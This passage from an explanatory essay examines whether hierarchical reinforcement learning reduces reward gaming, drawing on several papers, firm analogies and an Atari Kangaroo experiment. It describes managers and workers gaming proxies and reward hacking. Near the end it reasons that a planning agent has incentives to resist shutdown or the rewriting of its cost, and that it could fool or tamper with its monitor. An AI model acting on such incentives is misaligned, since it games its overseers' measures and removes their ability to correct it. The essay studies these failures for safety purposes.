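A worker that starts 10 metres away and ends 3 metres away has a ratio of 0.3. One that goes from 5 metres to 2 has a ratio of 0.4, which is slightly worse even though it finished closer. A ratio near 1 means the worker ended about as far away as it started.

Their method, BrHPO, trains both levels to lower this ratio. The worker loses reward when the ratio is high, and the manager's training steers it away from subgoals that produce high ratios. The manager still estimates each subgoal's value from the task reward alone, so the ratio doesn't distort those estimates as pseudo-reward would have in the two-door room.

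After training, the average ratio ranged from 0.13 for a robot arm reaching a point to 0.33 for the ant pushing a block, so the worker covered between 67% and 87% of the distance to its subgoals on average. The paper reports this ratio only for BrHPO, so we can't tell how much the method improved it. BrHPO had higher success rates than HIRO, three other layered methods and a flat agent on six tasks. Removing either half of the mechanism made the results worse, and removing the manager's half hurt more.

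HIRO did poorly at block pushing in these tests, although its own paper reports 92%. FeUdal Networks had also done poorly in the HIRO paper's tests. Comparisons between layered agents depend heavily on who sets them up, so ablations, which change one part of the same system, are better evidence than the rankings.

Asking for reachable subgoals creates a new proxy. The ratio is by definition 0, a perfect score, if the subgoal is where the agent already is. Luo and colleagues found that weighting the ratio too heavily made the manager overemphasize reachability and explore too little.

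*Subgoal Reachability in Goal Conditioned Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Bortkiewicz, Łyskawa and colleagues, 2024) describes a plainer case of gaming. Some methods test whether the worker can reach a subgoal and penalize the manager if it can't. If that penalty is too large compared with the task reward, the manager learns to set easy subgoals that don't advance the task.

Suppose finishing a task earns a reward of 1. An ambitious plan currently succeeds one time in ten, and the worker misses four subgoals along the way. With a penalty of 0.01 per miss, the plan is worth 0.1 − 0.04 = 0.06, so the manager should keep trying it. With a penalty of 0.05, it is worth 0.1 − 0.2 = −0.1, and the manager does better by setting no difficult subgoals. The worker then never gets the practice that might have made it competent. Bortkiewicz and colleagues report that only a narrow range of penalties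 works in practice.

This is a problem for claim 1, which relies on the higher level to correct the lower one. Here the worker pursues exactly the goals the manager sets, and the manager games the proxy.

### Thresholds and deadlines

Many workers receive their pseudo-reward only if they finish within some distance of the subgoal. If the subgoal is a doorway and the threshold is a metre, the worker can satisfy the proxy by stopping on the near side of the wall, which leaves the agent in the wrong room. If the threshold is very small, an untrained worker never receives any reward.

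Bortkiewicz and colleagues set the threshold to a chosen quantile of the distances by which the worker missed its last 1,000 subgoals. The threshold therefore shrinks as the worker improves. If the quantile is the median and the median miss is 40 centimetres, the worker must finish within 40 centimetres of the subgoal.

They added this to two existing methods and tested them on four tasks. The adaptive version did better than the original methods with carefully tuned thresholds in every combination of method and task except one. When they deliberately spoiled the tuning of the originals, the adaptive version did as well or better in almost every combination for at least one of the three quantiles they tried. This comparison favors the adaptive version, because the best quantile varied from task to task. The quantile therefore still has to be tuned, though this is easier than tuning the original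 thresholds.

An adaptive threshold also makes the success rate almost useless for monitoring. With the median as the threshold, about half of all attempts succeed on a given measurement, however skilled the worker is. If the typical miss grows from 40 centimetres to 120, the threshold grows too, and the success rate barely changes. A reviewer should therefore plot the threshold itself. Someone deploying the agent may also want to cap it, so that the standard can't keep loosening as the worker gets worse.

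A subgoal can be too loose about time as well as place. In one of the four tasks, a ship must pass through a drawbridge at the moment it opens. The ship has no brakes, and it loses all its momentum if it hits the bridge. "Be at the bridge" is a poor subgoal here because a worker can satisfy it by arriving early and then crash. A method called HiTS uses *timed subgoals*, which also specify when the worker should arrive. These help with non-stationarity too, because without a specified time, the same subgoal leads to earlier arrivals as the worker gets faster.

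There is some evidence that deadlines help with precision. When Bortkiewicz and colleagues made a robot-arm task demand 4 and then 10 times more accuracy, performance fell less with HiTS than with HAC, an older method without deadlines. The two methods differ in other ways, so this doesn't isolate the effect of timing. Deadlines also leave other loopholes open, since a worker can still arrive on time at the wrong edge of the accepted zone.

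### Options that disappear

Options trained on the task reward alone tend to collapse in one of two ways. Either each option lasts a single step, so the manager chooses every move, or one option does the whole task, so the manager has nothing to choose. The agent may still earn a high return. *Learnings Options End-to-End for Continuous Action Tasks* (2017) explains that single actions are enough to solve any such task optimally, so the return gives the agent no incentive to keep the options.

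The stopping rule makes the first kind of collapse likely. If the manager always picks the best available option, choosing again is worth as much as that option, and continuing with the current one can't be worth more. Training can therefore raise an option's chance of stopping but never lower it.

The usual fix is a *deliberation cost*, a margin by which a new option must beat the current one. Suppose continuing is worth 4.9 and choosing again is worth 5.0. Without a margin, training pushes the option to stop, but with a margin of 0.2 it pushes the option to continue. But if the margin exceeds any gain from switching, the agent will stick with one option, which is the second kind of collapse. Klissarov and colleagues list a more general solution as an open problem. Researchers still use the stopping rule, and *Temporally Extended Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) applies the option-critic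 to neural networks that switch among specialized sub-networks.

The agent is maximizing exactly the reward the designer gave it, so this collapse isn't proxy gaming. It still matters for safety, because someone may have approved the design because it has layers. An agent whose options all last one step works as a flat learner, and none of the arguments for layered goals apply to it. Checking the average length of each option reveals the collapse and takes a few minutes.

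### Old orders and new workers

HIRO handles stale data by rewriting the manager's old orders. Suppose that last week the manager ordered "5 metres east" and a clumsy worker moved 1 metre. Today's worker would make those same movements only if the order were "1 metre east", so HIRO replaces the stored order with that one. It chooses the new order from ten candidates: the original order, the change that actually happened, and eight random orders close to that change. It picks the candidate that would make today's worker most likely to take the recorded actions.

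In Nachum and colleagues' tests, the agent often did quite well without this correction, but it made a large difference on the two block tasks. *Guided Cooperation in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Model-based Rollout* (2023) later compared several ways of relabelling subgoals in an ant maze. All of them sped up learning, and HIRO's approach beat HAC's, which treats the place the worker reached as if it had been the subgoal.

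As a side effect, relabelling removes the gap between the goal the manager set and what the worker did. This matters for claim 1 because that gap is the best evidence that the worker gamed its goal. If the worker fell short only because it is early in training, no such evidence is lost. But if it found a trick that earns its pseudo-reward, the relabelled record will show the trick as success at a slightly different goal. The original goals should therefore go into a separate log that training never touches.

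Training the worker first and then freezing it also avoids stale data. Nachum and colleagues tried this with 2 million steps of practice on random goals. It worked better than HIRO's correction in a simple task of gathering apples and avoiding bombs, but worse in the harder navigation tasks. Those tasks need different movements at different stages, and a frozen worker can't learn new ones when it needs them.

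Stale data can also affect where an agent uses its options. Klissarov and colleagues describe agents that use experience to learn where each option is likely to succeed. If an option fails somewhere early on, the agent stops trying it there and never practices it enough to improve, so the area where the agent will use it keeps shrinking. One remedy is a bonus for trying options where practice is most likely to improve them. Like stale orders, this problem is unstable learning rather than proxy gaming, because no level gets a higher score from it.

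### Why hierarchy helped

In *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?*, Nachum, Tang and colleagues (2019) tested four explanations for the advantage of agents like HIRO. A manager makes fewer decisions, so it might learn faster, and it commits to each one for longer, so it might explore further. Its decisions are also more meaningful than forces on the joints, which could help with learning or with exploration. The researchers tested these explanations on four ant tasks, running each method five times for 10 million steps.

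They first separated two uses of the manager's ten-step interval: how many steps of reward the manager learns from at a time, and how long it keeps the same subgoal while gathering experience. For learning, all intervals above one step worked about equally well. Keeping subgoals for longer helped on three of the four tasks, but didn't fully explain the advantage over flat agents.

In the next experiment, they trained a flat "shadow" agent alongside HIRO, with 70% of its training data from its own experience and 30% from HIRO's. If the manager's decisions made learning easier, the shadow agent should have fallen behind. When it learned from three steps of reward at a time, it matched HIRO on three tasks and did slightly worse in the maze. A flat agent that learned in the same way from its own experience alone made no progress. Better experience therefore explained most of HIRO's advantage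 over the flat agent.

Finally, they built two non-hierarchical agents that imitate how a hierarchy explores. *Explore & Exploit* switches at random between a policy trained on the task reward and a policy trained to reach random places. *Switching Ensemble* trains five policies on the task reward and switches among them at random. Each matched HIRO on three of the four tasks. Both worked much better when they kept the same policy for several steps before switching.

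The researchers conclude that most of the benefit came from exploration. They caution that they tested only a few hierarchical designs and didn't test whether skills transfer to new tasks. They also found that manager and worker did better as separate networks than as one network with two outputs, as did the policies in the flat alternatives. A 2008 study by Nicholas Jong, Todd Hester and Peter Stone had also identified exploration as a key benefit, on much simpler tasks.

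### What this means for claim 3

Better exploration lets an agent escape some reward traps. In the block-pushing task, the ant earns reward for approaching its target, but walking straight ahead pushes the block into the path. Going around the block earns more reward overall, so an agent that tries the detour will learn to prefer it, and a layered agent is more likely to try it. This supports a weak form of claim 3, though a flat agent with good exploration gets the same benefit.

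The coin in the two-room task is a different kind of trap, because staying with it earns more reward than reaching the goal. An agent that explores better will find the coin sooner and have just as much reason to stay. Similarly, an agent that explored badly in CoastRunners might never have discovered the three reappearing targets in the lagoon, and might have finished the race instead. So when the reward itself is wrong, better exploration, the main proven advantage of layered agents, could make gaming more likely.

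The feudal argument for hiding the task reward from the worker is all that remains of claim 3. The 2019 study doesn't test this argument, because its task rewards weren't faulty. A fair test would need a faulty reward and a flat agent that explores as well as the layered one.

### What a learned description leaves out

FeUdal Networks' manager describes its goals in terms it has learned, and those terms limit what it can ask for. Nachum, Gu and colleagues (2018), in *Near-Optimal Representation Learning for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how much return this can cost. In the simplest case, the manager sets a new goal at every step. Suppose that for every action in every state, some goal makes the worker produce almost the same result, and let ε be the largest difference in the probabilities of what happens next. The best manager limited to those goals then loses at most

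C·ε, where C = 2γ·R_max/(1 − γ)²,

compared with the best policy of all. R_max is the largest reward, positive or negative, that a single step can give.

The bound is loose. With γ at 0.99, C is 19,800 times R_max, while no two policies can differ in value by more than 200 times R_max, so the bound is informative only if ε is below about 0.01. If the manager sets a goal every ten steps, C falls to about 2,070 times R_max and the limit on ε rises to nearly 0.1, but the goals must then be able to reproduce every possible ten-step behaviour.

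The theory also led to a practical way of learning the description, which is to train it so that the agent can predict where it will end up from its current state and its next few actions. On the ant tasks, the result was the only learned description that worked nearly as well as giving the manager the robot's coordinates, even when the robot's only information about its position was a tiny overhead image. Most of the alternatives failed completely. *Probabilistic Subgoal Representations for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that a more stable description also makes learning steadier at both levels, since the worker's reward changes whenever the description does.

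None of this protects against gaming, because the bound compares the layered agent with the best policy for the reward as written. If that policy is to circle the lagoon, a small ε guarantees that a manager could circle it nearly as well. A poor description might prevent some gaming by accident, because the manager would be unable to specify the gaming behavior as a goal.

A learned description can also leave out something the designer cares about. In a task where the ant had to move a small block, the description came to emphasize the block's position much more than the ant's. That suited the task, because the reward depended mainly on the block. But if there had been a vase in the room and the description had ignored it, the manager couldn't have given the worker a goal of keeping the vase safe. As with thermometers, a reviewer can check for this by changing one thing at a time, such as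 the vase's position, and seeing whether the description changes.

### The present state

Klissarov and colleagues call non-stationarity a fundamental challenge for layered agents, one for which understanding remains limited in both theory and practice. They note that nobody has thoroughly compared ways of mixing the task reward with pseudo-rewards, although the mix determines which traps a worker inherits. They advise against using a hierarchy just because a task is hard. A hierarchy should help most when an agent faces many long tasks that share reusable parts. For a single narrow task, the effort of learning the layers may outweigh the benefit.

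A designer can avoid this instability by keeping one level fixed, either by training the workers on recorded data and then freezing them or by using a language model as the manager. The other level then has a fixed target. But freezing the manager also removes a mild safeguard, because only a manager that is still learning can stop setting a subgoal that the worker keeps gaming. A frozen manager will keep setting that subgoal, and the worker can get better at gaming it.

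## Finding what corrects the highest goal

A manager that is still learning drops a gamed subgoal only if the gaming lowers the manager's own reward. In a deeper hierarchy, that reward comes from the level above, where the same condition applies. This continues up to the top-level goal, which nothing inside the agent corrects. John and colleagues argue that pressure on the highest measure can limit gaming at every level below it. This is the best general argument for claim 1, that higher levels correct gaming by lower ones.

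### The proxy cascade

John and colleagues use the term *proxy cascade* for a chain of control in which each level's proxy becomes the goal of the level below. Their example is a firm that has to make a profit to survive. Management can't supervise every sale, so it judges the sales department by its revenue. The department judges its salespeople by how many calls they make.

| Level | Its own goal | What it measures below | How the level below can game that |
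|---|---|---|---|
| Management | Profit | Sales revenue | Inflate revenue with an accounting trick |
| Sales department | Sales revenue | Number of calls | Cut calls short to fit more in |
| Salespeople | Number of calls | Nothing | |

Suppose a salesperson has 300 minutes a day on the phone. A 3-minute call leads to a sale 1% of the time, and a 10-minute call does so 5% of the time. A day of short calls means 100 calls and 1 sale on average, while a day of long ones means 30 calls and 1.5 sales. A salesperson judged on the number of calls will make the short ones. The department's revenue then falls, which hurts its managers' own results and gives them a reason to investigate and change the measure, even if they didn't foresee the problem.

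If the department inflates its revenue, profit falls and management has a reason to step in. If management doesn't step in, the firm may go bankrupt. John and colleagues call market selection a "hard constraint" on proxy failure inside a firm and expect it to affect every level.

Higher levels correct lower ones, so a failure high up also affects the levels beneath it. Once the department can fake revenue, it depends less on real sales and has less reason to worry about short calls. Nobody fixes the calls until the missing profit is large enough for management to act.

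A story about a Soviet nail factory, which John and colleagues call apocryphal, illustrates what happens without the market. The Central Committee rewarded the factory for the number of nails it made, so it made millions of flimsy ones. When the committee rewarded weight instead, the factory made one giant nail. The higher level of this hierarchy noticed the problem and changed the measure, but the hierarchy still failed because no level's success depended on whether anyone could use the nails.

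### What the top has to supply

A cascade can protect a layered agent only if the signal at the top tracks the real goal and arrives before the damage is done, and if something can remove or repair the part that failed. Even firms only partly meet these conditions.

Profit is itself a proxy. A factory can be profitable while it pollutes a river, and John and colleagues mention taxes on pollution as a way to correct this. In one of the 20 commentaries published with their article, Claire Robertson and colleagues write that social media companies use attention as a proxy for what people want to see. People attend to threats, so the feeds promote hostile content that users say they don't want. According to the commentary, Meta considered algorithms that would demote content that is "bad for the world", but dropped the idea because people spent less time on its platforms. The top-level measure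 did constrain a lower level in this case, but users were worse off. A cascade enforces whatever measure is at the top, so it supports claim 1 but not claim 4.

The biologist Milind Watve describes a cascade that breaks because several levels gain from the same gaming. Researchers and journals both benefit from an inflated impact factor, a score based on how often other papers cite a journal. Universities and funders benefit too, because the score saves them from reading the research. Watve argues that the people at the top of a business can at least monitor profit directly, while science has no agreed measure of progress. John and colleagues accept that such shared benefits can drive proxy failure. As noted earlier, layered agents have the same weakness when a manager gains from a worker's gaming.

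Fernández-Dols (2024), in *On abstract goals' perverse effects on proxies*, argues that most proxies are impossible translations of abstract goals into concrete measures. On this view, whether people call a proxy successful depends on their willingness to keep up an illusion. John and colleagues answer that a goal nobody can fully reach may still be worth approximating, and that the task is to identify the proxies that offer only the illusion. This answer works well for a goal like reducing the number of rats, because someone could survey a few streets and compare the result with the bounty figures. It is weaker for a goal like "be helpful", where two careful judges may disagree about whether an answer met it.

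The philosopher Tuomas Pernu points out that natural selection cannot suffer proxy failure, because it isn't one of the competitors. An animal can fool a mate or a predator, but it can't fake having descendants. By contrast, an artificial agent's top-level reward is a number that a program computes from readings, and the agent may find a way to raise that number without achieving what it is supposed to measure.

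Correction can also come too late. John and colleagues suggest that some gaming is visible inside firms because the market hasn't yet had time to punish it. They mention the American bank Wells Fargo, where strong sales incentives led staff to open accounts without customers' knowledge. A software agent can do much more in the same time. If it handles 1,000 tasks an hour and the first reliable sign of trouble comes after a week, it will have mishandled up to 168,000 by then. If the harm is irreversible, a late signal can only protect people who haven't yet been affected.

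The signal may also be too weak to trigger a correction. Mihnea Moldoveanu, who studies management, describes a salesperson who earns 10% on the first $1 million of sales in a quarter, 15% on the next million and 20% on anything above that. The salesperson earns $400,000 in commission by selling $4 million at an even pace over the year, but $650,000 by booking all of it in one quarter. Annual sales are the same either way, so a manager who looks only at them sees nothing wrong, and the extra $250,000 won't bankrupt a large firm.

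Some marsupials illustrate the same slack in nature. One researcher watched 18 newborn opossums race for 13 teats. The race favours infants with strong forearms over healthier rivals that grew more evenly. John and colleagues speculate that this early investment in forearms may have limited how marsupials could evolve, since there are no marsupial whales or bats. Marsupials have nevertheless survived. Bankruptcy and extinction stop only the most severe gaming, so a great deal of it can persist.

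Finally, Jonathan Bartlett objects that selection can remove a bad proxy or reward a good one that already exists, but creating a better one takes a separate act. John and colleagues reply that selection still limits which firms and animals can exist. Both points can be true, but Bartlett's matters more for a single agent, which has no population of rivals to replace it.

Even with a population of agents, selection can miss the worst cases. Suppose a developer trains 100 agents, 20 of them game their goals, and a test detects 15 of those. Discarding the 15 leaves 85 agents, of which 5, or about 6%, still game their goals, down from 20%. But those 5 use tricks the test can't detect, so running it again removes none of them. If the developer trains the next generation from the survivors, those tricks may spread.

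### Losses between levels

A hierarchy can also fall short without any gaming, because some of the goal is lost each time one level passes it to the next. For example, if each of four links preserves 90% of the goal it receives, about 66% (0.9⁴) reaches the bottom. If each preserves 99%, about 96% does. This assumes that the losses are independent and that nothing repairs them along the way.

The economist Oliver Williamson built this kind of compounding loss into a model of firms in 1967. In his model, each new level lets a firm employ many more people, but a smaller share of their work serves the goals of those at the top. Eventually another level costs more than it brings in. Anyone adding levels to an agent faces the same trade-off, since each level must contribute enough to make up for the loss at its link.

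Monitoring from the top helps when it bypasses the links. If the top level inspects the finished work directly and recovers half of the missing 34%, the share rises to 83%, whereas making one of the four links perfect would raise it only to 73%. But if the top level relies on reports passed up through the same four links, and each link drops one report in ten, only about 66% of the problems reach it. Even fewer will reach it if links tend to drop reports of their own failures. If the top-level goal is wrong, perfect links will transmit that wrong goal in full.

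Moldoveanu doubts that monitoring can ever be complete. A firm hires a specialist because the specialist knows the task better than the manager does, so the specialist can usually find a way to satisfy a measure without serving its purpose. He suggests remedies such as hiring supervisors who used to do the job and bringing in outside experts, but says none is fail-safe. John and colleagues agree that the gap in knowledge matters but point out that gaming needs neither expertise nor intention, so a reviewer shouldn't assume that a simple worker is safe.

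Another remedy is to put less weight on the measure. John and colleagues retell the story of Lincoln Electric, which paid its typists by the keystroke until some apparently spent their lunch hours tapping the same key. In economic models of pay, the easier a measure is to distort, the weaker the reward attached to it should be, which helps explain why so many firms pay fixed wages. A designer can't copy this by halving a worker's pseudo-reward if that is its only reward, because the same behaviour would still score highest. Stopping training earlier or mixing in other signals comes closer.

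### Arms races and useful failures

Correcting one way of gaming a proxy often leads to another. John and colleagues use the term *proxy treadmill* for an arms race in which one side finds an easier way to produce a proxy and the other requires more of it or adds new measures. One of their examples is pregnancy. In the ancestors of humans and other primates, the mother's body used a hormone as a sign that an embryo was viable. Embryos evolved a hormone that mimics it, and mothers' bodies came to require more. Embryos now produce enormous quantities of the hormone, in a form that lasts longer in the blood.

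It is hard for one institution to stop inflating a measure while its competitors continue. Princeton University tried to stop grade inflation, but no other university followed. Students began to rank Princeton lower, and it gave up the policy.

A manager and a worker that both keep learning could end up in the same position. The manager tightens its test, the worker's score drops, and then the worker finds a new way to pass. A reviewer can detect this by measuring the true result after each correction. If the worker's score recovers every time but the true result doesn't, the corrections are only changing how the worker games the test.

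The race need not go on forever. Heather Browning and Walter Veit describe how their field, animal welfare science, came to rely on stress hormones because they were easy to measure, and so neglected animals' positive experiences. They expect that a few carefully chosen measures of different aspects of welfare could settle into a reliable set. John and colleagues point out that companies have repeatedly found ways around the rules on medicines, yet medicines are much safer than when people sold arsenic as a universal cure.

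Zeb Kurth-Nelson and colleagues similarly argue that balancing several different goals approximates what matters better than pushing one goal to an extreme. John and colleagues reply that an agent that chooses consistently among its options behaves as if it ranked them by a single number. Combining several proxies therefore produces one larger proxy, which can also fail. They agree that the combination is often safer, because the weaknesses of its parts may offset one another. They also suggest giving separate teams separate measures and limiting what the teams share. In a layered agent, this would mean several checks on the worker that use different information.

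David Haig adds in his commentary that people may strive harder for excellence when they don't know how someone will judge their work. Dayan and Hinton proposed hiding information for efficiency, and Haig's point gives it a safety purpose as well. A worker that never receives the results of a check can't learn from them how to pass it. But if the manager uses the check to decide the worker's reward, each reward reveals a little about the check.

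Gaming at a low level can even help a higher-level goal. The sweetener aspartame misleads the sense of taste, triggering the tongue's receptors about 200 times as strongly as sugar does, and many people choose it because they want sweetness without the calories. John and colleagues use the term *proxy appropriation* for cases like this, where a lower-level failure serves a higher-level goal. The number of gamed subgoals is therefore a poor measure of harm, since some of them may not harm the overall goal.

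Appropriation is more worrying when the higher goal is itself faulty. John and colleagues' examples include fast food that exploits the brain's reward system for profit. Suppose a manager earns reward for customer ratings, and one of its workers writes replies that overstate what the company has fixed. Customers rate these replies highly, so the manager learns to use that worker more often. The manager has selected for the worker's fault, the opposite of what claim 1 predicts.

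### Shortening the list of possible behaviours

A hierarchy can also reduce gaming without detecting it, by limiting what the agent can do. The formal basis is the theorem by Skalse and colleagues that rules out almost every unhackable proxy when the agent may use any randomized policy. The theorem still holds when the agent is limited to policies that score well on the proxy, or to policies that are nearly deterministic. It applies to any set that contains at least one policy along with every slight adjustment to that policy's probabilities.

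The result is different for a finite list of policies, which has no volume. Skalse and colleagues prove that if at least two policies on the list lead to different behaviour, every true reward has an unhackable proxy that neither rates all policies equally nor copies the true ranking. Only some infinite sets without volume allow such a proxy.

Their cleaning robot can illustrate how a hierarchy might use this. The proxy that counts only the attic was hackable when the robot could clean any combination of rooms. Now suppose a manager chooses the robot's work and can order only these rounds:

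| Round | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| All three rooms | 1 | 3 |
| Attic and bedroom | 1 | 2 |
| Stay in the dock | 0 | 0 |

The same flawed proxy is now unhackable, because no switch from one round to another raises the proxy while lowering the true reward. The designer made it so by leaving out the rounds that would have exposed the flaw.

This protection is weak, however. The first two rounds earn the same proxy reward, so the robot may never clean the kitchen. The protection disappears if the manager can pick a round at random each day. Cleaning the attic and bedroom on nine days out of ten earns an average proxy reward of 0.9 and an average true reward of 1.8, while cleaning everything on seven days out of ten earns 0.7 and 2.1. The first policy scores higher on the proxy but is worse for the owner. Many learning algorithms choose partly at random during training, so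 a real manager may well be able to do this.

The finite-list result also applies to a flat agent that never randomizes, because such an agent has a finite number of policies in a finite environment. A hierarchy makes the list shorter and easier to inspect. A manager that picks one of 4 fixed options at each of 3 decisions has 64 possible plans, which a person could review one by one. A flat agent that chooses among 4 moves in each of 25 squares has 4²⁵ policies, or about a million billion.

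The theorem guarantees that a safe proxy exists for the short list, but the designer's proxy may not be it. The proof derives the safe proxy from the true reward, which the designer can't write down. The list also changes if the workers change. A worker that is still learning may respond differently to the order "clean the attic" next week.

Skalse and colleagues also warn against assuming that a task is safe because it is narrow. The reward for a narrow task is hackable over the full set of policies if it is treated as a proxy for everything people value. A worker's subgoal is one such task. The researchers conclude that preventing hacking requires limiting either the possible policies or the optimization.

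### A fixed cost at the top

Claim 4 is that layering can repair a flawed goal, not just make it less dangerous, as a short list of behaviours can. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, proposed an architecture in 2022 that is a useful test of this claim because it combines hierarchical planning with an explicit top-level goal.

LeCun's agent plans with a learned model of the world. Its higher levels plan in abstract terms over long periods, and each step of an abstract plan becomes a target for the level below. The agent looks for plans with a low cost. Part of this cost is an *intrinsic cost*, which the designers build in and training can't change. A learned *critic* predicts the future intrinsic cost of a situation, so the agent doesn't have to simulate every plan to its end. LeCun argues that such an agent would be steerable, because all its planning would serve costs that people had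 chosen.

Fixing the intrinsic cost prevents the agent from learning a different top-level goal, but it also preserves any mistake in that cost. The lower levels only search for ways to reduce the cost, and a better planner reduces a badly chosen cost more effectively.

Choosing the cost well is the unsolved part. LeCun's suggestions include counterparts of hunger, pain and curiosity. A robot that incurs a cost when its battery runs low has a reason to secure its power supply and to stop people from switching it off. The problem would remain without hunger, because almost any goal gives an agent reasons to keep running and acquire resources. An agent whose goal is to design a better solar cell can't do so after being shut down. Curiosity is harder to remove than hunger, since the agent may need it to learn.

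LeCun also wants the cost to include terms that make the agent care about people, but nobody knows how to write them. One approach could be to have people rate video clips for how well the humans in them seem to be doing, train a network to predict the ratings, and freeze it. The network would have to score scenes unlike any in its training data. The agent might discover that a film of smiling people lowers its cost as much as real smiling people do, and start making such films. If the frozen network takes its input from the agent's learned description of the world, and that description keeps changing as the agent learns, the network will be scoring inputs that no longer mean what they meant when people rated the clips.

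Errors in the critic create a separate problem, because a search for low-cost plans also favors plans whose cost the critic underestimates. Suppose the critic badly underestimates the cost of one plan in a million. An agent that compares ten plans will almost never come across such a plan, but one that compares ten million will find about ten, and they will look like the best plans it has found. The same critic therefore becomes less reliable as planning becomes more capable. A hierarchy doesn't remove this effect, since the planners at every level search for low cost.

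The architecture might do better with one suggested addition, a monitor that records how much each part of the cost contributes to the agent's plans at each level. Saving energy would normally dominate the planning of individual movements, while concern for people would dominate a plan for the day. If the desire for resources suddenly dominated the day's plan, the monitor would make the agent plan again at a higher level or change how it generates plans. This is a check on the top-level goal, and it suits a hierarchy because the normal balance differs from level to level.

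The monitor could detect a shift in the agent's motives, but it would depend on the same scores as the planner. Suppose concern for people normally accounts for 80% of the expected benefit of a day's plan, and the monitor raises an alarm below 50%. A plan to make films of smiling people might get 99% of its expected benefit from the faulty score for human wellbeing, so the monitor would raise no alarm and would rate the plan as unusually considerate. Like the upper control loop that reads only the faulty thermometer, the monitor has no independent measurement. The modification also doesn't specify how to write the monitor, and the agent might be able to tamper with it.

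The correction therefore has to come from people outside the agent who compare its results with what they wanted and rewrite its cost. John and colleagues quote two business writers who advise assuming that any metric will drift unless someone regularly validates it by independent means. People must also remain able to rewrite the cost, which an agent that plans far ahead may have reason to prevent. Suppose the agent expects a total cost of 10 if its cost stays the same. If its owner rewrites the cost, the agent will behave differently, and its total measured by the original cost will be 50. Preventing the rewrite would therefore reduce its expected total by 40. The designer can counter this by giving the manager no subgoals and the workers no actions that could affect the rewrite.

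## Testing a layered agent against a flat one

People can correct an agent's highest goal only if they notice that the agent is failing to meet it, and a high score can hide the failure. The most direct test of layering is therefore to give a layered agent and a flat one the same faulty reward and measure what each achieves apart from the reward. Most comparisons of the two measure only the reward.

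### What a fair test needs

The test needs a reward that flat agents reliably game, since otherwise both agents may behave well and the result means little. It also needs a separate measure of the real goal, which neither agent receives during training.

Giving both agents the same information is harder. Layered agents often come with a list of subgoals, a reward for each one, or rules for choosing among them, and all of these are hints about what the designer wants. Separating the effect of the hints from the effect of the layers requires testing four agents.

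| | Task reward only | Task reward plus the designer's hints |
|---|---|---|
| Flat | Does the reward trap a flat agent? | Do the hints alone get it out? |
| Layered | Do layers alone get it out? | Do layers make better use of the hints? |

Many papers compare only the top left cell with the bottom right one, which mixes the two effects.

*Hierarchical reinforcement learning with natural language subgoals* (2023) includes a good example of a careful flat baseline. The layered agent's manager gives a pretrained worker a written instruction every eight steps. The flat agent used the same network design as the manager. It learned from the same expert actions and also practised predicting the written instructions. It learned the easier tasks but not the harder ones. Since it had access to all the same data as the layered agent, a lack of data doesn't explain why it fell behind.

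### Punching monkeys in Kangaroo

In the Atari game Kangaroo, the player is a mother kangaroo who climbs ladders from floor to floor to reach her joey. She earns points for punching the monkeys that throw coconuts at her. Flat agents tend to settle in a corner and punch until time runs out.

*Boosting Deep Reinforcement Learning using Pretraining with Logical Options* (Ye, Chau and colleagues, 2026) compared five agents on this game. The plain flat agent learned with PPO from the last four screen images. A second flat agent also received symbolic data about the objects on the screen.

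The researchers built their layered agents from options they had trained separately and then frozen. Experts in the games chose the rewards for these options. The climbing option earned 20 points whenever the player reached certain positions. The researchers trained it in a modified game with no coconuts, where losing a life returned the player to the last platform reached. The fighting option earned a point for scoring with a punch and lost a point for each life lost, while other options dodged coconuts.

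A *logic manager* chose among the options by applying hand-written rules to the symbolic data. For example, the rules for Donkey Kong, another of the games, were to climb if nothing was nearby, jump if a barrel was close, and use the hammer if the level had one.

The combined agent mixed the logic manager with a neural policy that learned from the game's score. Its probability of taking an action a was

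β·L(a) + (1 − β)·N(a),

where L(a) is the probability under the logic manager, N(a) is the probability under the neural policy, and β is a weight between 0 and 1. In Kangaroo, the rules for setting β favour the logic manager when time is short or nothing is nearby. They favour the neural policy when something is nearby and there is plenty of time.

The fifth agent had a learned neural manager instead of rules. Ye and colleagues describe it only as "a hierarchical neural manager", so it probably chose among the same options, but they don't state this.

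| Agent | Layers | Hand-written rules | Score | Share reaching the third floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat PPO | No | No | 14,592 | 0 |
| Flat PPO with symbolic inputs | No | No | 14,247 | 0 |
| Learned neural manager | Yes | No | 10,601 | 0 |
| Logic manager | Yes | Yes | 2,238 | 0.3 |
| Logic manager with neural policy | Yes | Yes | 5,351 | 0.6 |

### Rules or layers?

The learned manager was layered, but it kept punching for points like the flat agents. If climbing was among its options, training on the score taught it to fight even though it could have climbed at any point. This is what we would expect from the two-room task for a manager that can choose the coin's square as a subgoal.

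Only the agents with hand-written rules climbed the ladders. Symbolic inputs weren't enough, because they showed agents where the ladders were but gave them no reason to climb. This result counts against claim 3, that intermediate goals keep an agent out of reward traps, if the claim is that layers alone do this. It supports the narrower claim that a hierarchy is a convenient place to put a designer's knowledge of which subgoals matter.

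The experiment leaves one of the four cells empty. No flat agent received the 20-point reward for climbing or practised in the game without coconuts. A flat agent with that help might have climbed just as well, in which case the layers would have added nothing.

Another result in the paper makes this more likely. Ye and colleagues recorded the logic manager playing the game and used that experience to train DQN and C51, a relative of DQN that predicts the whole range of possible returns instead of the average. Once trained, both acted as flat agents, with no manager or rules. They reached the fourth floor in every run, while the logic manager itself reached it in only 30% of runs. Ordinary DQN and C51 never reached the second floor. As with the flat "shadow" agent that learned from HIRO's data, good training experience mattered more than having layers when acting.

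### Why the score misleads

In the table, the three agents that never reached the third floor have the three highest scores. A reader who saw only the scores would conclude that the rules made the agents worse.

Score can be a poor measure of climbing, even among agents that climb. The C51 agent trained on the logic manager's experience reached the fourth floor in every run and scored 8,193. Ordinary C51 scored higher, at 13,854, without ever leaving the ground floor. The DQN agent trained on the manager's experience also reached the fourth floor in every run, but it scored 114,665, about 14 times as much as its C51 counterpart.

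That DQN score also shows that climbing can earn more points than punching in the corner, nearly eight times what flat PPO earns. Agents get stuck in the corner because its points are easy to find. In the two-room task, by contrast, staying with the coin really is the best policy. Kangaroo therefore tests claim 3 but provides little evidence about claim 4, that layering repairs a badly chosen top-level goal.

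Discounting blurs this distinction. The agents trained with a discount factor of 0.99 per step, so points that arrive 500 steps later count for less than 1% of their value. Punching could maximize the discounted return even though climbing earns a higher final score.

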